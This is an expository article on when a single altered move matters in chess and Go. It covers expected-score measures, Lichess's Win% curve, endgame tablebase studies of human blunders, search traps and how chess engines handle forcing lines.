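# Critical positions in chess and Go: when one altered move decides the game and when it changes nothing

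## How one move can decide a game or change nothing

Chess and Go are board games in which two players take turns, see the whole board and use no dice, so the result depends only on their moves. In a critical position, the choice among plausible moves greatly changes the likely result, and a single wrong move may lose the game. In a quiet position, there is no immediate threat and several plausible moves are worth nearly the same, so choosing one over another rarely matters. Computer programs now play both games well enough for researchers to roughly quantify the difference between critical and quiet positions.

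In chess, each side starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns on a board of 64 squares. A piece captures an enemy piece by moving onto its square. A player whose king is under attack must end the attack on their next move. If no legal move does so, the player is checkmated and loses. Many games end in a draw, for example because neither side has enough pieces left to force checkmate or because the players agree to a draw.

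Chess notation names a square by a letter for its column (a to h, from White's left) and a number for its row (1 to 8, from White's side). A capital letter stands for the piece that moves, with N for the knight because K is the king. A move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture. Three dots mark a move by Black, so 3...Nf6 means Black's third move puts a knight on f6.

Two openings illustrate that move. The first begins 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Bc4. White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn on f7, which only Black's king defends. If Black brings out the second knight with 3...Nf6, a natural-looking move that attacks the queen, White plays 4.Qxf7 checkmate. The king cannot take the queen because the bishop protects it, and the king has no safe square. Beginners often lose this way, and the pattern is called scholar's mate. The pawn move 3...g6 stops the mate by blocking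 the queen's path to f7. White can renew the threat with 4.Qf3, but now 4...Nf6 is a good answer because the knight blocks the queen's new path.

The second opening, the Italian Game, begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4. White has brought out a knight instead of the queen, so only the bishop attacks f7 and there is no mate. Black's two usual moves here are 3...Nf6 and 3...Bc5. The passive 3...Be7 is also playable but leaves Black slightly cramped. 3...Nf6 is standard here but loses in the first opening because White can reply with mate there.

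### Value, and the cost of an altered move

Comparing cases like these requires a measure of what a move is worth. The usual measure is the expected score, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. It is the average result of the games that could follow from a position, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. This average depends on who is playing, so its definition has to include each player's policy. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing moves that gives each legal move a probability. After 3.Bc4 in the first opening, for example, one player's policy might give 3...g6 a probability of 0.7 and 3...Nf6 a probability of 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other moves.

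*On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) defines the two quantities needed for games "like Go and Chess". V(s) is the expected score from position s when both players follow their policies. Q(s, a) is the expected score when the player to move plays move a, regardless of their policy, and both players follow their policies afterwards. Shah and colleagues discount later rewards. We instead follow *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sets the discount factor to 1 for board games, so that the final result counts in full however long the game lasts. Scores are from the perspective of the player choosing the move.

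V is the average of Q over the moves that the policy might produce:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a)$$

An altered move is a move that someone plays in place of the one they would normally have chosen. The cause might be a slip of attention, a piece of advice or, in a neural network, an edit that a researcher makes to the network's internal activations. The definition is the same for all of these. Write $a_0$ for the normal move and $a'$ for the altered one. Both start from the same position and the same players continue, so subtracting one expected score from the other isolates the effect of the single change:

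$$\text{cost} = Q(s, a_0) - Q(s, a')$$

In the first opening, Q(s, 3...Nf6) is 0 against an opponent who will see the mate. If 3...g6 leads to a level game with an expected score near 0.5, playing 3...Nf6 instead lowers Black's expected score by about half a point.

This quantity is close to one used in textbooks, the advantage of a move, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as Q(s, a) − V(s). If a player always makes the same move in s, V(s) equals Q(s, $a_0$), so this quantity is the advantage of $a'$ with its sign reversed. If the player varies, averaging this quantity over the moves they might normally have made gives V(s) − Q(s, $a'$), which is the same result. Advantages average to zero under the player's own policy, so unless all the moves in that policy are equally good, some have a positive advantage. Altering a move can therefore help, in which case this quantity is negative.

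Q(s, $a'$) is an average over complete games, so it already includes everything that follows from the altered move. If the move leads to the loss of a pawn ten moves later, counting that loss separately would count it twice. Chess moves involve no chance, so each move leads to one definite position, and Q(s, a) is the value of that position. The averaging equation applies again at every turn, whichever player is moving, so V does not change on average if the players keep to their policies. An exact V would drop at the altered move itself, and later changes would only reflect which of their usual moves the players happened to pick.

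An engine (a chess-playing program) only estimates V, and its estimate can lag behind the true value. For example, a program that only counts pieces would rate the game as level after 3...Nf6 in the first opening, because neither side has captured anything. Its evaluation would collapse one move later, after 4.Qxf7. Someone reading the graph of evaluations would place the losing mistake on move four, although Black had already made it on move three. Real engines look much further ahead, but their evaluations can lag in the same way when a refutation lies beyond their search.

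The Italian Game shows how much Q depends on the players. After 3...Nf6, White can try 4.Ng5, attacking f7 a second time, and Black's one solid reply is 4...d5. After 5.exd5, the standard move is 5...Na5. The obvious recapture, 5...Nxd5, is extremely risky because White can sacrifice a knight with 6.Nxf7 and draw Black's king into the middle of the board. 3...Nf6 is a good move for a player who knows this, but Q(s, 3...Nf6) is lower for one who would always play 5...Nxd5, even though the position and the move are the same.

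### Perfect play and fallible players

Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* points out that a program able to follow every line to the end of the game would need only three evaluations: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. On the scale used here, these are 0, 0.5 and 1. If both sides then play perfectly, a move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss lowers the player's result by half a point, and one that turns a win into a loss lowers it by a full point. Any other move leaves the result unchanged, even if it looks clumsy. Exact values exist for endgames with few pieces, but nobody has them for chess as a whole.

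In this idealised setting, no move can improve a player's prospects. Lichess, a free chess website, likewise explains on its help page that, from an engine's standpoint, a player can only keep or reduce the chances of winning, because a position with a strong move available is already good before anyone plays that move.

Go has even fewer possible results. Players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, with Black going first. Stones do not move once placed, but a player captures and removes an opponent's connected group by filling the last empty point next to it. Another rule prevents players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession. The player who controls more of the board wins, though rule sets differ on how to count it. White receives points as compensation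 for going second, commonly 6.5 or 7.5, and the half point rules out ties. Without ties, a move followed by perfect play from both sides either leaves the result unchanged or turns a win into a loss.

Fallible players make the cost continuous. Return to the first opening and suppose, with invented figures, that Black scores 0.5 on average after 3...g6. After 3...Nf6 White notices the mate with probability p. When White misses it, Black is attacking the queen and scores 0.6. The cost of 3...Nf6 is then

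$$0.5 - 0.6\,(1 - p)$$

Against an opponent who always sees the mate, the move lowers Black's expected score by 0.5. If White sees it half the time, the move lowers the score by 0.2. If White sees it one time in ten, the move raises the score by 0.04, so allowing mate in one is slightly better. This does not contradict Lichess's observation, which concerns the value under best play, but it does mean that how bad a move was depends on who plays the rest of the game.

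### Centipawns and winning chances

The direct way to estimate V and Q is to have the players in question play many games from the position, which is often impractical. The usual substitute is an engine's evaluation, most often from Stockfish, a free program much stronger than any human. Evaluations are measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) gives the customary values of the pieces as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so an evaluation of +300 corresponds roughly to an extra knight. It need not mean an actual extra knight, because, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains, the score also includes king safety, the activity of the pieces and the pawn structure. Some programs report the score from White's side and others from the side of the player to move. Here, a positive number is good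 for the player whose move is under discussion.

Equal differences in centipawns do not mean equal differences in results. From −200 to 200 is 400 centipawns, and so is from 200 to 600. But as *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) notes, the first takes a player from a likely loss to a likely win, while the second starts and ends at a likely win. Lichess therefore converts centipawns, c, into what it calls Win%:

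$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right)$$

The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A level position gives 50. Since many level games end in draws, the figure is better read as an expected score multiplied by 100 than as the chance of winning outright. The curve was fitted to human games. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), by the curve's developer, describes 75,000 data points from Lichess games played in June 2022 between players rated at least 2300, which is strong for the site.

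Putting a loss of 100 centipawns through the formula at different starting points gives the following.

| Evaluation before and after | Win% before and after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −100 | 50.0 to 40.9 | 9.1 |
| +300 to +200 | 75.1 to 67.6 | 7.5 |
| +500 to +400 | 86.3 to 81.3 | 5.0 |
| +800 to +700 | 95.0 to 92.9 | 2.1 |

The same concession lowers the expected score more than four times as much in a level position as in one that is already won by a wide margin. This is because the expected score W changes with c at the rate 0.00368208 × W × (1 − W), which is largest at W = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as W approaches 0 or 1. Dropping 300 centipawns from equality lowers the expected score by 25 percentage points, while dropping 300 from +1000 lowers it by less than 5.

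Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use this curve in *Hallucinations on the Board* to label moves. They subtract the Win% after the move played from the Win% after the engine's best move. This difference measures the loss from altering a move only when the player's normal move is the engine's best one. If a weak player's usual move gives away 5 points and they switch to one that gives away 6, the switch loses about one point.

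They also take Lichess's cut-offs for an inaccuracy, a mistake and a blunder to be 10, 20 and 30 points. On those cut-offs, a slip of 300 centipawns from equality is only a mistake, yet Lichess's help page calls it a major blunder. The mismatch may come from a difference in scale, since *Lichess Game Analysis Model* writes the curve on a range from −1 to 1, where the same slip measures 0.50, well above a cut-off of 0.30.

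More important is that the curve belongs to a particular group of players. The Lichess blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, analysed about 4,500 recent tournament games and kept those between closely matched opponents with at least one rated above 2500. Grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess, turn an advantage into a win more reliably, so their curve is steeper. Fitting the same kind of formula gave a constant of 0.007545, about twice the Lichess figure. At +100 it yields an expected score of 68 per cent where the Lichess curve yields 59, and a slip of 100 centipawns from equality costs 18 points instead of 9. (The fit is too generous to the leader from about +300 upwards, and the blogger preferred a differently shaped curve for that reason.)

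The curve is steeper still for engines, if a second-hand report is right. A Lichess forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, cites Stockfish's documentation as equating +100 with a 50 per cent chance of winning and almost no chance of losing, which makes an expected score of about 75 per cent. The comparison is rough because the three figures may rest on different versions of Stockfish, but a steeper curve for engines is what one would expect. Researchers have to choose among such curves. *Game Intelligence* (2023), for instance, uses percentages from games that Stockfish played against itself to measure how many points human players gave away. The result is the number of points an error would lose if an engine took over for both sides, which may be far from the number the human players actually lost by it.

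Every curve averages over all positions with the same evaluation, but two positions at +100 can differ enormously in how hard they are to play. Lichess acknowledges that Stockfish can evaluate whether a move is sound but not how difficult it is to find. A converted evaluation is a reasonable first estimate of how much an altered move hurts a player's chances, but a poor one when the next few moves are unusually easy or hard for the players involved.

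### Why a changed move often costs little

Most altered moves are harmless for ordinary reasons, the simplest being that the alternatives are nearly as good. Chacoma and Billoni (2024), in *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players*, show two positions from one game between low-rated players, each with Stockfish's three best moves for White. In the first position, the evaluations are +0.37, +0.37 and +0.35 pawns. In the second, they are +2.96, −4.11 and −4.46, because one rook move attacks the king and queen and wins the queen, while every other move leaves White much worse off. Playing the third-best move instead of the best in the first position lowers White's winning chances on the Lichess curve by about 0.2 percentage points. Playing the second-best move in the second position lowers them by about 57.

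Chacoma and Billoni say that any *rational* choice is acceptable in the first position, but White could still spoil it by giving away a bishop. A quiet position has several good moves, but it can also have bad ones. In the first opening above, Black can stop the mate in several ways, including 3...g6, 3...Qe7 and 3...Qf6. The position is still critical because a move that many beginners would play on general principles loses at once.

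Sometimes an altered move has no lasting effect. A game that starts 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 and one that starts 1.Nf3 d5 2.d4 reach the same position with the same player to move, so V is the same in both. Chess players call this transposition. But Black may answer 1.Nf3 with something other than 1...d5, and then the two move orders lead to different games. The disadvantage of starting with the knight is an average over both possibilities, and for most players it is probably tiny.

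A wasted move can also be repaired if the opponent cannot exploit it immediately. In the Italian Game, 3...h6 develops no piece and gives White somewhat more freedom in the centre. But White has no winning reply, and Black can play the knight to f6 a move later, reaching a slightly worse version of a normal position. In the first opening, White is already threatening mate in one, so the same 3...h6 loses at once to 4.Qxf7 mate.

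Finally, a move may give up some advantage without changing the result because the player is so far ahead. In the bottom row of the table, White gives back a pawn's worth of advantage from +800 and is still winning easily. A Go player who leads by 20 points near the end can give up two and still win by 18. Errors by the losing side also hardly matter once the game is clearly lost. For this reason, Lichess warns that long, one-sided endgames can raise a player's accuracy score even when the play was not very good.

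Small losses can still add up. A player who starts from equality and gives away 50 centipawns six times, while the opponent gives nothing back, falls from 50 to 25 on the Lichess curve. Each loss lowers the player's score by less than 5 points, too little to earn even the mildest label, whichever scale the cut-offs refer to. If the game began as a theoretical draw and ended as a theoretical loss, and the opponent made no mistake, then exactly one of the six moves gave up half a point by turning the draw into a loss, and the other five didn't change the result under perfect play. We usually can't identify that move from an engine's evaluations, which fall evenly across all six.

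## Solved chess endgames, where the cost of every move is known

Once few enough pieces remain, anyone can look up which move gave up a win or a draw. An endgame tablebase is a database that lists every position with a given set of pieces and its result under perfect play. Complete tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, for a total of more than 400 trillion positions.

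### Working backwards from checkmate

An engine searches forwards from the position on the board, and at some point it has to stop and estimate. A tablebase program starts from finished games instead, so it never needs an estimate. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks each checkmate as a loss for the player to move. Then it applies two rules over and over:

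- If at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is a win.
- If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the position is a loss.

When a full pass adds no new marks, every position still unmarked is a draw. Some of these are stalemates, which the rules count as draws because the player to move has no legal move but their king is not under attack. In any other unmarked position, no move wins, but at least one leads to another unmarked position. Both players can therefore avoid losing for as long as they like.

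In one position with king and queen against king, White's king is on c6, White's queen is on h7 and Black's king is on c8. If it is Black's turn, the king can only go to b8 or d8, and White then mates with the queen on b7 or d7, respectively, so the position is lost for Black. If White's king is on c5 instead and it is White's turn, White can move the king to c6 and reach that lost position, so this one is a win for White. Captures and pawn promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so the program has to solve those endings first.

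On the scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, the two rules amount to a single equation. If $s_a$ is the position after move a, valued from the opponent's side, then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left(1 - V^*(s_a)\right)$$

Comparing these values for two moves shows exactly how much worse one is than the other under perfect play. But a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and some theoretical wins take longer than that.

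Good players can misjudge the true result of an endgame. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, notes that correct endgame play can seem artificial and counterintuitive. Lichess, which hosts a partial eight-piece tablebase, gives an example from a 2000 game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky. White could have won, although players would normally expect a draw in that type of ending because Black's bishop is on the right colour of square.

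### How many of the legal moves lose value

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to study when people make mistakes. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result under perfect play. They decided against using an engine to label mistakes because it may prefer one of two moves that lead to the same result. Outside solved endings, researchers have little choice but to use an engine. They can measure the move gap, which is the difference in evaluation between the best and second-best moves, or set a cut-off for how bad a move must be to count as a blunder. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), for instance, sets the cut-off at a drop of 10 percentage points in the player's estimated chance of winning.

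Their data came from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They extracted the positions with at most six pieces, recorded the move each player made and looked up the value of every legal move. This gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players. They left out positions in which the player to move was already lost, since no move could worsen the true result.

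Suppose a position has n legal moves, of which b are blunders. Anderson and colleagues call the ratio b/n the position's blunder potential. If someone replaces the player's move with one picked uniformly at random from all the legal moves, each has probability 1/n, so the probability of losing value is

$$\sum_{\text{blunders}} \frac{1}{n} = \frac{b}{n}$$

This is exact because the tablebase shows which moves are blunders and every move is equally likely to be chosen. It doesn't depend on the player's strength.

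A position with 2 blunders among 20 legal moves has a blunder potential of 0.1, and one with 18 blunders among 20 has a potential of 0.9. If every blunder turns a win into a draw and both sides then play perfectly, a random move loses an average of 0.05 points in the first position and 0.45 points in the second.

A random pick may be the player's normal move. If the replacement has to be different and the normal move was sound, the probabilities rise slightly, to 2/19 and 18/19. When only one move keeps the result, any replacement for it is a blunder. Such positions were common in both sets of games, and so were positions where very few moves are blunders.

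People do far better than random choice, of course. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model roughly reproduces how often they go wrong. In the model, a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, which makes the probability of a blunder

$$\frac{b}{c\,(n-b) + b}$$

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. For the two example positions, the formula gives these probabilities of a blunder:

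| Who chooses the move | 2 blunders among 20 moves | 18 blunders among 20 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% | 90% |
| Amateur (c = 15) | 0.7% | 37.5% |
| Tournament player (c = 100) | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The figures for people come from a fitted curve, so results in a real position could differ considerably. Still, they suggest that strong players almost never blunder when most moves are sound, but that a position with 18 possible blunders is still risky for them.

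### Skill and thinking time

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 points per game. Anderson and colleagues found that blunder rates fall smoothly as ratings rise, then level off near the top of the rating range.

The position mattered more than the player's rating, though. Among amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, the weakest blundered less often at each level of blunder potential than the strongest did when it was 0.2 higher. A player rated 600 points above an opponent would win almost every game. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3, although the amateurs had only three minutes each per game.

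The amateurs' blunder rate barely changed until they had about ten seconds left, then climbed steeply. In a longer version of the study with the same title, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) report that players with ten seconds left blundered on roughly 5 to 7.5 per cent of moves, depending on their rating. Under extreme time pressure, the rate was close to 11 per cent regardless of rating.

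Players blundered more often on moves they spent longer on. They blundered on 4 per cent of moves played almost instantly and on more than 8 per cent of moves that took over three seconds. As Anderson and colleagues suggest, players seem to notice when they are unsure and spend longer on those decisions, but the extra time doesn't fully make up for the difficulty. Thinking longer probably doesn't itself make moves worse. A long think is therefore some evidence that a position is critical.

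### Predicting who will blunder

Anderson and colleagues compared the three influences by training decision trees to predict whether an amateur would blunder. They used 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| Blunders and sound moves for both the player and the opponent | 75% |
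| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| All of the above | 75% |

Adding ratings and time to the features of the position did not improve the predictor's accuracy. For the tournament players, accuracy was 77 per cent, again from the position alone. Anderson and colleagues also ran an online quiz in which 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and had to pick the one where White had blundered. The players were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the model on the same task.

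Skill looks like a weak predictor of blunders here partly because the positions differ so much. Anderson and colleagues took 25 positions with over 500 recorded blunders each and predicted blunders in each position separately. Average accuracy was 62 per cent using ratings alone, 54 per cent using time alone, and 63 per cent using both.

Anderson and colleagues also compared positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of blunders. The opponent's possible replies then became the most useful information for predicting blunders, giving 70 per cent accuracy on their own. When only one move was sound, players blundered more often if the opponent would have had many ways to go wrong after the blunder. This makes sense because a blunder is harder to recognise when its refutation is hard to find. When only one move was a blunder, the relationship was reversed, and they do not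 explain why.

An accuracy of 75 per cent is also less useful in practice than it sounds, because blunders are much rarer in real games than in this balanced sample. If 5 per cent of moves were blunders, and a predictor flagged 75 per cent of them but also 25 per cent of the sound moves, only about 14 per cent of its warnings would be right. Blunder potential ranks positions well by risk, but most players usually find a sound move even in a risky position.

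### Random and plausible replacements

Altered moves in real games are rarely random. Someone who is tired, distracted or following bad advice will usually still play something that looks sensible. If q(a) is the probability that the alteration produces move a, the probability of losing value is

$$\sum_{\text{blunders}} q(a)$$

Blunder potential is the special case in which q(a) is 1/n for every move. Other kinds of alteration can reverse the ranking of positions. In the position with 2 blunders among 20 moves, suppose one blunder is so natural that it accounts for 40 per cent of replacements. The risk is then at least 40 per cent, four times the blunder potential. In the position with 18 blunders among 20 moves, suppose the 2 sound moves are two ways of recapturing a piece. A player who decides against one recapture will probably choose the other, so the risk may be only a few per cent.

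In one endgame of king and queen against king, White has a king on g3 and a queen on d7, Black has a king on a8, and it is White's turn. Of White's 31 legal moves, 3 turn the win into a draw. Moving the queen to a7 or b7 lets the king capture it, and moving it to c7 is stalemate. A move chosen at random therefore loses the win about 10 per cent of the time.

Few players would give the queen away, but a method beginners often learn can lead to stalemate. They drive the king into a corner by keeping the queen a knight's move away from it (two squares in one direction and one to the side) and copying each step the king takes. If Black's king has just stepped from b8 to a8, copying it moves the queen from d7 to c7, which is stalemate. A player who doesn't know when to stop copying will make this mistake every time.

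Half-learned rules like this might explain why stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in several endgame positions that occurred thousands of times in the amateur games. The pattern held when Anderson and colleagues looked only at slower moves by players with at least ten seconds left on the clock. They tentatively compare it to children who first say "spoke", switch to "speaked" when they learn the past-tense rule, and later return to "spoke".

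Blunder rates also vary with how a position arose. For positions that occurred often, Anderson and colleagues compared blunder rates after the opponent's two most common previous moves. The rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10 per cent of these positions, and by at least 20 points in more than 1 per cent, even though the board and the blunder potential were the same in both cases. One possible reason is that the preceding moves direct a player's attention to different parts of the position.

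A program trained to predict human moves can give a rough estimate of q. *Otter* (2026) describes one whose wrong predictions are usually reasonable alternatives to the move the player made. For players rated below 1100, the actual move is among its five top predictions about 86 per cent of the time, so most plausible replacements come from a short list. But like earlier models, the program predicts blunders less often than people make them, because each individual blunder is rare in the training games. A risk calculated from its probabilities would probably be too low.

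Blunder potential is still a reasonable measure on average. Blunder rates generally rose with the number of blunders available, even up to positions with only one sound move, where Anderson and colleagues had thought players might do well because that move is often obvious. The measure is much less reliable for a single position, where the chance of a blunder may depend entirely on whether the tempting move is one.

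### What an exact value leaves out

Two bare kings are a draw, and neither player can lose. King, rook and bishop against king and rook is also a draw from most positions that arise in games, but the defence is so difficult that the side with the bishop often wins. The English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it 27 times out of 27. A tablebase gives drawn positions in both endgames the same value, 0.5.

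A defender might be able to choose between exchanging everything, leaving bare kings, and entering a drawn ending with a rook against a rook and bishop. Under perfect play, the choice makes no difference. If in practice the defender would lose half of those rook endings and draw the rest, choosing the rook ending lowers their expected score from 0.5 to 0.25.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest that passing up a draw that is hard for the opponent in favour of an easier one could count as a softer kind of blunder, though they don't measure it. Jansen, in *Using Knowledge About the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, points out that a player can only do better than the true value if the opponent makes a mistake, so the aim in a drawn position is to make mistakes likely. (People also score unequally from some positions that engines call equal, as *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*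 (2026) reports.)

Won positions also differ in difficulty. In the 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne played two games with a queen against a rook defended by Belle, a chess computer using a tablebase. Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* reconstructs both games. Each began from a position where perfect play wins the rook or mates within 31 moves, so the fifty-move rule let Browne waste 19 moves.

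Browne wasted 27 moves in the first game, and Belle claimed a draw. Every position was still a theoretical win, so by Anderson and colleagues' definition he never blundered. Under the fifty-move rule, however, his 33rd move turned the win into a draw. Haworth's list shows that he had wasted 18 moves by move 32 and that the 33rd wasted 2 more. His 32nd move had wasted 4, but he could still win after it.

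In the second game, Browne wasted exactly 19 moves and won on move 50, the last one possible. Belle sometimes had several defences that would hold out equally long against perfect play, and it apparently picked among them at random. Haworth modelled opponents of different strengths and found that some of these defences were harder to play against than others. On move 10, for example, one rook move was better against a weak opponent and another against a strong one. He estimates that the best choices would have gained Belle about 0.3 of a move on average against someone of Browne's skill, which might have been enough for a second draw.

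## Traps in chess: how a forcing reply punishes one move

In the middle of a chess game, as in a solved endgame, a move loses when the opponent has a reply after which no defence works. Programmers represent this as a game tree, in which each position branches into the positions that one more move can produce. To punish a mistake, the opponent needs only one good move at each turn, but that move has to work against every reply the player has.

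In a quiet position, a player has at least one adequate answer to whatever the opponent tries. Black can meet each of White's many reasonable continuations after 3...Be7 in the Italian Game, for example. After 3...Nf6 in the first opening, however, Black has no answer to 4.Qxf7.

Forcing moves make a mistake easier to punish because they limit the replies the opponent has to consider. Suppose the opponent can win in three moves, and the player has 30 legal replies to each of the first two. The opponent then needs an answer to 30 × 30 = 900 defences. If the first two moves are checks that allow only 2 legal replies each, there are 4. Even the best defence loses in both cases, but most opponents would find the win only in the second.

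### Search traps

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, turn this structure into a definition. A side has a k-move winning strategy if

$$\exists a_1\ \forall b_1\ \exists a_2\ \forall b_2 \cdots \exists a_k:\ \text{that side wins}$$

The a's are the winning side's moves and the b's are the other side's defences. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A player in position s is *at risk* if some legal move m gives the opponent a k-move winning strategy. The position after such a move is a *level-k search trap*.

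In the experiments, k seems to count half-moves by both sides after m, although the definition, read literally, counts only the winning side's moves. (A half-move is one move by one player, which programmers call a ply.) Ramanujan and colleagues state that a search of k + 1 half-moves from s can find a level-k trap, and all the levels they test are odd. With k counted in half-moves, 3...Nf6 in the first opening leads into a level-1 trap, and levels 3, 5 and 7 correspond to mate in two, three and four.

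They concentrate on shallow traps, from about level 3 to level 7, because a winning strategy poses little threat if it is too long for the opponent to work out. The opening example accounts for this with p, the probability that White notices the mate.

A player can be at risk without being in a critical position. One legal move that allows a quick mate is enough to put a player at risk, even if nobody would consider playing it. A player who will soon be mated whatever they do is also at risk, although their choice no longer matters. A move that loses the queen without allowing a quick mate is not a trap under this definition.

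### How common traps are

Ramanujan and colleagues looked for traps in two sets of 200 games. Grandmasters played the games in the first set. In the second, GNU Chess, a free chess program, chose the moves, except that on average one in three was random. The researchers searched the positions after 15, 31, 47 and 63 half-moves of each game for traps up to level 5, or up to level 7 in the earlier positions from the GNU Chess games.

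After 31 half-moves, roughly 7 to 10 per cent of the semi-random positions contained a trap. After 47 half-moves, as many as 15 per cent did, compared with about 12 per cent of the positions from grandmaster games. Ramanujan and colleagues describe the grandmaster figures as lower, but the difference after 47 half-moves could easily be due to chance, because 12 per cent of 200 positions is only 24, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

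At around move 24, roughly one grandmaster position in eight had a legal move that allowed a short forced mate. Grandmasters would reject many of those moves at a glance, so this figure is a poor measure of how often they were in real danger. But it does show that a program can't safely ignore chess moves just because most of them are harmless.

### The trapped rook

Most punished mistakes in chess cost material rather than leading straight to mate. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, therefore add the *soft trap*. It needs three ingredients:

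- h is the evaluation, here from the side of the opponent who is trying to punish the move.
- Δ (delta) is the smallest gain in that score that counts as significant.
- k is the length of the sequence that secures the gain.

From a position s, the opponent has a k-move (h, Δ) advantage strategy if they can reach a position s′ with

$$h(s') \ge h(s) + \Delta$$

A player falls into a soft level-k trap by making a move that gives the opponent a k-action strategy guaranteed to gain Δ. The formal definition mentions only a sequence of k actions, but Ramanujan and colleagues introduce it as a guaranteed strategy, so it must work against every defence. If Δ is large enough, the gain amounts to a win and the soft trap becomes an ordinary one.

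If White takes Black's queen with a queen and Black recaptures, Black's score rises by nine pawns, measured from the position after White's move. This even exchange is therefore a soft trap under a literal reading of the definition. Measuring what a move loses requires comparing it with the best alternative, or at least applying h only after the captures are over.

In one example, Black is in check. A 2-ply search, which looks one move ahead for each side, selects the king move to h8. White then advances a pawn to f5, and Black's rook has no safe way out. Black can stall for two moves by checking with the bishop and then opening an escape route for the rook along the e-file, but White replies by bringing a rook into line with Black's. Black must then give up at least a queen and a rook for White's queen.

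The right move was to advance the g-pawn to g6, which blocks the check. The pawn also guards f5, which makes White's pawn advance less dangerous.

Losing a queen and a rook for a queen amounts to losing a rook, usually valued at about five pawns. If the position was level before the mistake, that would lower Black's winning chances on the Lichess curve from 50 to about 14 percent. White's winning reply is forcing because nearly everything Black can do next loses material, even though the reply is neither a check nor a capture.

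The 2-ply search considers Kh8 and f5, then stops and evaluates the position. Neither side has captured anything yet, so the score looks normal. Black's two delaying moves and White's replies take four more plies, so White's first capture comes at about the eighth. An 8-ply search is deep enough to show that Kh8 loses material, so it chooses g6.

Ramanujan and colleagues also found g6 with less computation, by having two 2-ply searchers play the game out after each candidate move. At the start, neither player can foresee the loss of the rook, but each new position gets its own 2-ply search, so White finds the captures once they are close enough. Playing the game out can therefore expose a mistake that the same player misses when choosing the move.

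They then examined 50 complete grandmaster games and report that 26 (52 per cent) contained at least one soft trap. They counted a soft trap when an 8-ply and a 2-ply search disagreed significantly about the value of the best move, but they don't say how large the disagreement had to be. This test could also pick up missed opportunities, where the deeper search finds a strong move for the player rather than a danger.

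A per-game figure also makes soft traps sound more common than they are per move. If a typical game has 80 positions and each has the same independent 0.9 per cent chance of containing a soft trap, 52 per cent of games will have at least one. Soft traps probably cluster in sharp games, so the rate per position may be higher. Still, the result is consistent with all but a few positions being safe for a shallow searcher.

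### How chess programs follow forcing lines

Searching every line to 8 plies takes a lot of computation, and some forcing lines will run past any depth limit. Chess programs have long handled this by searching some lines further than others.

One method is quiescence search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation at the time was considered accurate only when there were no unresolved captures or checks. If a search ends with a queen taking a defended pawn, counting pieces gives a gain of one pawn. Quiescence search plays out the recapture and finds a net loss of eight pawns. It keeps following such moves until the position is quiet, before the program applies its evaluation.

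This would not be enough to save the rook in the example. After Kh8 and f5, it is Black's turn. A standard quiescence search allows the side to move to decline every capture, so it would report no loss for Black. Searching one half-move further might expose White's capture of the rook, but if Black uses that half-move to check with the bishop, White has to answer the check first. The loss can then fall beyond the search limit again, a problem called the horizon effect.

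*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the same pattern in its account of the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. One side has an unstoppable threat, but the other can delay it with a string of checks and attacks that each demand a precise answer. The program detects the loss only when the delaying moves run out. Deep Blue therefore searched deeper along pairs of moves in which one side's forcing move leaves the other little choice.

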